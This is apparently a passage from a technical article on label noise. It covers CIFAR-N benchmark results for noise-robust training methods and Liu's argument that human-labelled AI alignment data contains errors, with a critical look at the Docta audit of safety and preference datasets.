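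The evidence is weaker for individual classes. Nine of the ten CIFAR-10 classes had p-values below the usual 0.05 threshold, the exception being "automobile". For CIFAR-100N, the overall p-value was 5.2 × 10⁻¹⁶, but only about half of the classes passed the threshold. Wei and colleagues suggest that the noise in the other half can be treated as class-dependent. However, each CIFAR-100N cluster has only about 100 images with one label each, so the test could easily miss a real difference.

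### Peer loss and CORES on human labels

The benchmark gives better evidence, because it measures how much the difference affects training. Wei and colleagues trained networks with about twenty methods on the human labels, then repeated most of these runs on synthetic labels with the same transition matrix. The two sets of labels have the same error rates for each class but differ in which images are mislabelled. In the table, "lost" is the accuracy with synthetic noise minus the accuracy with human noise, in percentage points. The other columns give percentage accuracy on clean test labels, averaged over five runs.

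| Method | Random 1 | Worst | Lost on Worst | CIFAR-100N | Lost on CIFAR-100N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 85.02 | 77.69 | 9.00 | 55.50 | 1.20 |
| Peer loss | 89.06 | 82.00 | 4.67 | 57.59 | −0.85 |
| CORES | 89.66 | 83.60 | 1.67 | 61.15 | −0.72 |
| CORES with consistency training | 94.45 | 91.66 | – | 55.72 | – |
| ELR | 91.46 | 83.58 | −1.64 | 58.94 | 1.05 |
| DivideMix | 95.16 | 92.56 | 0.99 | 71.13 | 0.65 |
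| PES | 95.06 | 92.68 | – | 70.36 | – |

(The paper's own summary gives 0.29 as DivideMix's loss on Worst, because the figures in that row are one column out of place. The value here comes from its full results.)

With human noise, cross-entropy's accuracy drops nine points on Worst. It also drops 6.01 points on Random 1 and 4.35 on Aggregate, so the unusual way Worst was built doesn't explain the problem. Peer loss drops about half as much as cross-entropy on Worst, and CORES drops less than two points, so both methods keep an advantage over ordinary training on real mistakes. Even with ordinary training, though, every model trained on the human labels in *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (2023) was more accurate than the labels themselves, which the paper puts at about 82–83% accurate.

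Consistency training raises CORES's accuracy by eight points on Worst, to within about a point of the best methods. On CIFAR-100N it lowers accuracy by more than five points, which leaves CORES level with cross-entropy. The drop is surprising because consistency training had helped a great deal with simulated noise on CIFAR-100. Wei and colleagues ran this version with its default settings and don't explain the result, so the drop may come from the settings rather than the human labels.

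DivideMix and PES have the best results on both Worst and CIFAR-100N. Both methods treat images with suspicious labels as unlabelled and still learn from them. DivideMix also trains two networks and blends images. Part of the two methods' lead therefore comes from these extra techniques.

ELR, which keeps a network close to its early predictions, did better on human noise than on synthetic noise. So did its two-network version, ELR+, by 3.7 points on Worst, though its accuracy varied a lot between runs. On CIFAR-100, accuracy on human and synthetic noise differs by around a point in either direction, which is about as much as results vary between runs. Perhaps a 100-by-100 matrix captures most of the confusion between look-alike classes, so noise simulated from it is closer to human noise.

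Simple simulations may be good enough for some purposes. *LARP* (2025) studied how to filter a dataset before anyone knows which model will train on it, and found similar behaviour with Random 1's human mistakes and uniformly random ones.

### How networks learn human mistakes

Wei and colleagues also tracked how often a network trained with cross-entropy memorised a training image, which they defined as becoming more than 95% confident in its prediction for that image. The network became confident in wrong answers more readily with human labels than with synthetic labels from the same matrix. They attribute this to people making mistakes on misleading or ambiguous images.

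However, a network can be confident in a wrong label without having memorised it. Lim and colleagues define memorisation as the chance that a network predicts an image's recorded label after training on that image, minus the chance if the image is left out. To estimate this for Random 1, they trained 1,500 networks, each without a random 30% of the images under study, and did the same with matched synthetic noise. The networks often failed to learn the synthetic mistakes. With human labels, they more often predicted the wrong label even when they had not been trained on the image, so they must have learned the mistake from other images. For instance, pictures of deer that workers had labelled as horses formed tight groups of similar images. A sieve like the one in CORES would probably keep such labels.

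### CIFAR-N in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use CIFAR-N to test new methods, often with peer loss as a baseline. *Learning to Forget with Information Divergence Reweighted Objectives for Noisy Labels* (2025) reports 62.17% on CIFAR-100N for its new loss, against 57.59% for peer loss. *Step-E* (2025) uses CIFAR-N in place of synthetic noise, on the grounds that simple label flipping only roughly resembles the mistakes people make.

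The highest scores now depend on features from large pretrained models. *Label Noise*, whose worst-case analysis favours training as if the labels were correct, tried this with DINOv2, an image model that learned its features without labels. A linear classifier trained on those features and the noisy labels, with no correction, reached 95.71% on Worst and 83.17% on CIFAR-100N. ProMix, the strongest method on the CIFAR-N leaderboard at the time, scored 96.34% and 73.79%. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Margin Risk Minimization*, added a term that concentrates training on examples whose recorded label the model scores well above the alternatives. This raised the linear classifier's accuracy to 97.19% and 83.95%, which are among the best published results.

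In Wei and colleagues' benchmark, a network trained from scratch on the *clean* CIFAR-100 labels reached only 76.70% accuracy. A linear classifier with much better features can beat that while ignoring the noise, so a high score on CIFAR-100N is no longer good evidence that a method handles wrong labels well. *Label Noise* also estimates that, even in Worst, the right label is the most likely one for all but about 4% of images. If so, human noise depends on the image, but rarely strongly enough to mislead a classifier that groups similar images well.

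*Label Noise* also criticizes the leaderboard because many entries come with hard-coded settings. It chose its own classifier's settings by cross-validation on the noisy labels. Someone with only noisy labels would need a procedure like that, since they would have no clean test set for finding good settings.

Because CIFAR-N has clean labels, researchers can also use it to test how well a method finds wrong ones. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained networks on Worst until they reproduced at least 99% of the wrong labels, so checking for labels that disagree with the networks' predictions would find at most 1% of the mistakes. They instead calculate which of the network's weights an image and its label would change in further training, and flag the image if this pattern looks more typical of another class once they swap the label.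 With one type of network, the method found 72% of the wrong labels in Worst, and 97% of the labels it flagged were wrong. On CIFAR-100N, it found 45% of the wrong labels, with similar precision.

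## How did this work shape Liu's view of the data used to align language models?

Developers of language models pay people for judgements too, such as whether an answer is harmful or which of two answers is better. They train models on these judgements, called alignment data, to make the models behave as intended. Liu (2023) argued in *The Importance of Human-Labeled Data in the Era of LLMs* that alignment data contains human errors, as did the image labels he had studied.

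In the paper, Liu responded to a hope, common at the time, that language models had made human labelling unnecessary. Models learn mostly from unlabelled text and had begun to label data themselves, but Liu argued that they also make mistakes. In one report he cites, GPT-4 sorted reviews into positive and negative with 93% accuracy, compared with 95.3% for well-trained annotators. That comparison is now old, but his main point doesn't depend on it. Developers still use human judgements to define what a model should and shouldn't do, so a wrong judgement becomes part of what the model is trained to learn.

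Liu's example comes from Anthropic's red-team data, in which people tried to get a model to give harmful answers. In one record the model explains how to make a weapon, and the human rating is 1. Liu reads this as "rarely harmful" on a scale where 4 is "severely harmful", and calls it an annotation error. The example shows an error only if the rating measures harm. If it measures something else, such as how well the red-teamer thought the attack had gone, the 1 could be an honest rating.

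He warns that careless labels also create "a false sense of security". A developer who tests a model against labels with the same mistakes may think the model is safer than it is.

### Remedies from the earlier work

Most of the remedies come from Liu's own research. He cites his papers with Yiling Chen, his co-author on peer prediction, for incentives that reward careful annotators. He cites two methods he developed with Zhaowei Zhu for automatic audits, both of which compare the labels of similar examples. He cites CORES and the covariance correction that followed it for training that tolerates wrong labels. He mentions peer loss only in a warning, as one of several methods that need assumptions or prior knowledge, and he cites his analysis of rare examples in the same warning.

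He also recommends keeping annotators' disagreements. If four of six people call an answer toxic, a majority vote records "toxic", while a soft label records "67% toxic". He draws on work with Jiaheng Wei and others, which found that training on several people's separate labels can work better than merging them first. A soft label might also make a model less overconfident, although he cautions that models and people are often unsure about different examples.

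Liu wanted the output of language models to be audited separately, because its low cost might lead people to trust it too readily. In 2024 he, Wei and others published a method for measuring hallucination, meaning false statements by a model, without gold-standard answers.

### Estimating noise from similar texts

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested the claim about alignment data in *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility*. Liu was a corresponding author of the paper, which appeared at ICLR in 2024. Their tool, Docta, builds on the two audit methods he had cited. Unlike peer loss, which the paper does not cite, Docta estimates the whole transition matrix.

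Docta uses the labels of similar texts instead of collecting several labels for each text. A pretrained model turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together, and Docta finds each text's two nearest neighbours. It assumes that all three texts have the same true label and treats their recorded labels as if three annotators had labelled a single text.

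Take "unsafe" as the positive class, so that p is the share of unsafe texts, and e₊₁ and e₋₁ are the noise rates for unsafe and safe ones. If annotators make their mistakes independently, then

P(a text has the label "unsafe") = p(1 − e₊₁) + (1 − p)e₋₁

P(a text and one neighbour both have it) = p(1 − e₊₁)² + (1 − p)e₋₁²

P(a text and two neighbours all have it) = p(1 − e₊₁)³ + (1 − p)e₋₁³

Counting the labels gives the left-hand sides, which leaves three equations with three unknowns. If half of the texts are unsafe and annotators get 10% of each class wrong, the three shares are 0.5, 0.41 and 0.365. Without mistakes, all three would be 0.5. The equations have a second solution, in which every label means its opposite. To rule it out, one has to assume that e₋₁ + e₊₁ is below 1, as peer loss does.

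Zhu and colleagues then reduce the matrix T to a single number, which they call credibility:

Ψ = 1 − ‖T − I‖ / √(2K)

K is the number of classes, I is the matrix for perfect labels, and ‖T − I‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the two. BeaverTails is a set of more than 300,000 exchanges with a chatbot, each marked safe or unsafe. Docta estimates that annotators marked 15.4% of the safe exchanges unsafe and 11.1% of the unsafe ones safe. Each rate counts twice, once for the missing correct labels and once for the wrong ones:

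‖T − I‖ = √(2 × 0.154² + 2 × 0.111²) = 0.268

Ψ = 1 − 0.268 / 2 = 0.866

That is 86.6 on the paper's scale of 0 to 100. Labels chosen by coin flips would score 50, and labels that are always wrong would score 0, even though reversing them would make them all correct.

To find individual mistakes, Docta scores how well each text's label matches the labels of its neighbours. If eight of ten neighbours share the label, the score is 0.97, and if only two do, it is 0.24. Docta then uses the transition matrix and Bayes' rule to estimate what share of the "safe" labels are wrong. It relabels that share of the "safe" texts, starting with the lowest scores, and does the same for "unsafe".

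### What the audit changed

Zhu and colleagues applied Docta to 11 datasets from five sources. Seven of the datasets contain the same online comments, about two million of them, known as Civil Comments, but each dataset labels them for a different trait, such as "insult" or "threat". On average Docta changed 6.16% of the labels, with a low of 2.22% for obscenity and a high of 15.11% for Anthropic's harmlessness data. The table compares some of these figures with Docta's estimated error rates and with a sample that a person checked.

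| Dataset | Labels changed | Estimated error rates for the two classes | Wrong labels in the checked sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments, toxicity | 4.82% | 29.7%, 22.7% | 8.99% |
| BeaverTails | 6.96% | 15.4%, 11.1% | 10.67% |
| SafeRLHF | 4.46% | 12.5%, 10.7% | 8.49% |
| Anthropic red-team | 12.36% | 17.4%, 18.7% | – |
| Anthropic harmlessness | 15.11% | 49.8%, 50.2% | – |

The overall share of wrong labels must lie between the two class rates. That puts it at 11.1% to 15.4% for BeaverTails, close to what the person found, and at 22.7% or more for toxicity, more than twice what the person found. In every row, Docta changed fewer labels than its own matrix implies are wrong, and Zhu and colleagues describe the cleaning as conservative. The 6.16% is therefore the share of labels Docta changed, and the share of wrong labels could be quite different.

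The 15.11% comes mainly from how Zhu and colleagues prepared the data. Anthropic's annotators compared two conversations and chose the more harmless one. The researchers split each pair, labelling the chosen conversation "harmless" and the other "harmful", even if both were harmful. Docta's estimated error rates for the resulting labels add up to 100%, the point at which labels carry no information. When the researchers kept the pairs whole, Docta flagged 5.4%. Using that figure instead of 15.11% would lower the average over the 11 datasets to about 5.3%.

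The red-team figure may have a similar cause. Zhu and colleagues split long conversations into single exchanges and gave each one the label of the whole conversation, so a harmless opening question could be labeled "harmful". In one exchange they list as corrected, the assistant only asks what the person needs help with. They also treat the red-team rating as a measure of harm, as Liu did.

### Did the labels get better?

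Zhu and colleagues trained Llama 2, Meta's language model, to pick the more harmful conversation in each pair. Accuracy was 63.74% with the original labels and 70.32% with the cleaned ones. But they tested each model on the same kind of labels it was trained on, and cleaned labels are easier to predict because Docta makes them more consistent with the labels of similar texts. When both models were tested only on pairs where the original and cleaned labels agree, accuracy rose only from 70.16% to 72.21%. On this fairer test, two older models, BERT and GPT-2, gained between 0.1 and 1.1 percentage points for BeaverTails, SafeRLHF and the red-team data.

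The rise in credibility after cleaning, from 86.6 to 92.4 for BeaverTails, is also weak evidence, because the score depends on how often neighbours' labels agree and Docta had just changed labels to increase that agreement.

People checked only a small part of the changes. For toxicity, in-house annotators reviewed 1,000 comments that Docta had flagged and 1,000 that it had not. They found 415 wrong labels in the flagged group and 189 in the other, so the paper reports that Docta detected 415 of 604 errors, or 68.71%. However, flagged comments made up half of this sample and less than 5% of the dataset. Weighting the two groups by their real sizes gives

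flagged and wrong: 4.82% × 0.415 = 2.0% of all comments

missed and wrong: 95.18% × 0.189 = 18.0% of all comments

By this calculation, Docta found about a tenth of the errors. The annotators also preferred the original label for 585 of the 1,000 flagged comments. If the annotators were right, relabelling everything Docta flagged made the toxicity data slightly worse.

The checked sample in the table gave a better result. It had 200 texts from each of three datasets, and the annotator saw labels and explanations from two versions of ChatGPT before deciding. Judged by the annotator's decisions, cleaning raised the accuracy of the toxicity labels from 91.01% to 95.26%, of BeaverTails from 89.33% to 95.88%, and of SafeRLHF from 91.51% to 96.63%. But Docta would change only about 9 to 14 labels in 200, so each gain comes from very few texts. To produce the toxicity gain, nearly all the changes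 would have to be right, which the larger check contradicts. The two groups of checkers may have had different ideas of what is toxic.

The larger check does support using Docta to choose comments for people to review. Docta changed 903 of the 1,000 flagged comments from "non-toxic" to "toxic", and annotators agreed with 342 of those changes, or 38%. Someone looking for missed toxic comments would probably find them much faster in that list than by reading comments at random. Zhu and colleagues estimated that this would save about 90% of the labour, assuming annotators had wrongly labelled 3% of all comments as non-toxic.

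### When neighbours share a mistake

Docta's equations assume that one transition matrix applies to every text, but the CIFAR-N data suggested that human labeling mistakes depend on the example. Zhu and colleagues reply that one can always group similar texts and treat the noise as uniform within each group. This is reasonable if noise rates change gradually between kinds of text, but the paper reports only one matrix per dataset.

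Grouping doesn't help when similar examples share the same wrong label, as with the deer labelled as horses in CIFAR-10N. Zhu and colleagues mention annotators who mark posts as harmful because they dislike the posts' politics. If enough annotators do this, similar posts will have the same wrong label, and Docta will treat the matching labels as evidence that the label is right.

Later work on preference data also drops the assumption that noise is uniform. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) argue that the chance of a reversed preference depends on the answers being compared. They estimate this chance for each pair from the answers' lengths, how predictable the answers are to the model, and how far apart the model scores them.

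In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the neighbour-based estimator that Docta uses. They added label noise to SafeRLHF and trained reward models, which score a language model's answers during alignment. The estimator cut the mean squared error from 0.089 to 0.079, and their own method cut it to 0.057. Their method also relies on similar texts having similar labels, but it leaves out examples that don't fit instead of correcting them.

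### Removing or relabelling

Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared these two treatments in a benchmark of 13 ways to clean preference data, which did not include Docta. The most consistent method used six reward models to compare the two answers in each pair, and flagged the pair if most of them ranked the annotator's rejected answer higher. Yeh and Li then trained Llama 3 8B on the cleaned data and scored its answers with a separate reward model.

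| Treatment of flagged pairs | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Reverse the preference | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |

Removing the flagged pairs helped on all four datasets, while reversing their preferences did harm on three. Yeh and Li explain that reversing a preference fixes only a simple mistake by the annotator. If both answers are harmful, neither order gives the model a good example. They read 50 of the flagged pairs in HelpSteer2 and found that many had a vague or incomplete prompt and some had a correct label.

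These results are indirect evidence against relabelling as Docta does it. The reward model that scored the answers may favour some of the same kinds of answers as the six used to choose which pairs to remove. Yeh and Li also acknowledge that, without true labels, they cannot tell how many of the flagged pairs were mislabelled.

### Why estimates of the noise differ

Pan and colleagues estimate that 38.97% of the labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's preference dataset, are noisy. That is about seven times the 5.4% that Docta flagged in Anthropic's harmlessness pairs, but the two figures don't cover quite the same data, because HH-RLHF also includes helpfulness pairs. Pan and colleagues used Cleanlab, a program that flags a label when a trained classifier confidently predicts a different one, and they report no human check.

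They also score each answer separately, although HH-RLHF only records which of two answers a person preferred. They don't explain how they converted the comparisons. If they labelled preferred answers "good" and rejected ones "bad", two equally good answers would get opposite labels, and a sensible classifier's prediction would differ from one of those labels. Docta's 15.11% figure came from this problem. For SafeRLHF, where each answer has its own severity level, their estimate is only 1.44%.

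*How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) cites two studies that used reward models to look for suspect preferences and put the noise in HH-RLHF above 25%. So one method compares a label with those of similar texts, another with a classifier's prediction, and a third with the scores of reward models, but none compares it with a verified answer.

Some of that disagreement is not error at all. Im and Li separate mislabelled preferences, which someone has reversed by mistake, from uncertain ones. In their model of uncertainty, a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability

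1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)) / ω))

where r is an answer's true quality and a larger ω means less certain judgements. With ω = 1, a quality gap of 3 leads people to choose the better answer 95% of the time. With a gap of 0.2 they choose it only 55% of the time. If the clean label is always the better answer, 45% of the labels for such close pairs are wrong. If the aim is to learn how people's preferences divide, the same labels are accurate data.

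In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues give more weight in training to pairs on which annotators agree, partly because some tasks are subjective. This limits the harm from close calls, but it also reduces the influence of questions on which people really differ. The soft labels that Liu recommended would keep the information about that disagreement.

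Civil Comments records what share of annotators found each comment toxic. For the Docta audit, Zhu and colleagues turned these shares into yes-or-no labels, with a threshold of 30% for toxicity and 10% for threats. A comment that a third of annotators found toxic therefore entered the audit as "toxic". If Docta changed it to "non-toxic", which was the majority view, the audit counted the change as a corrected label error.
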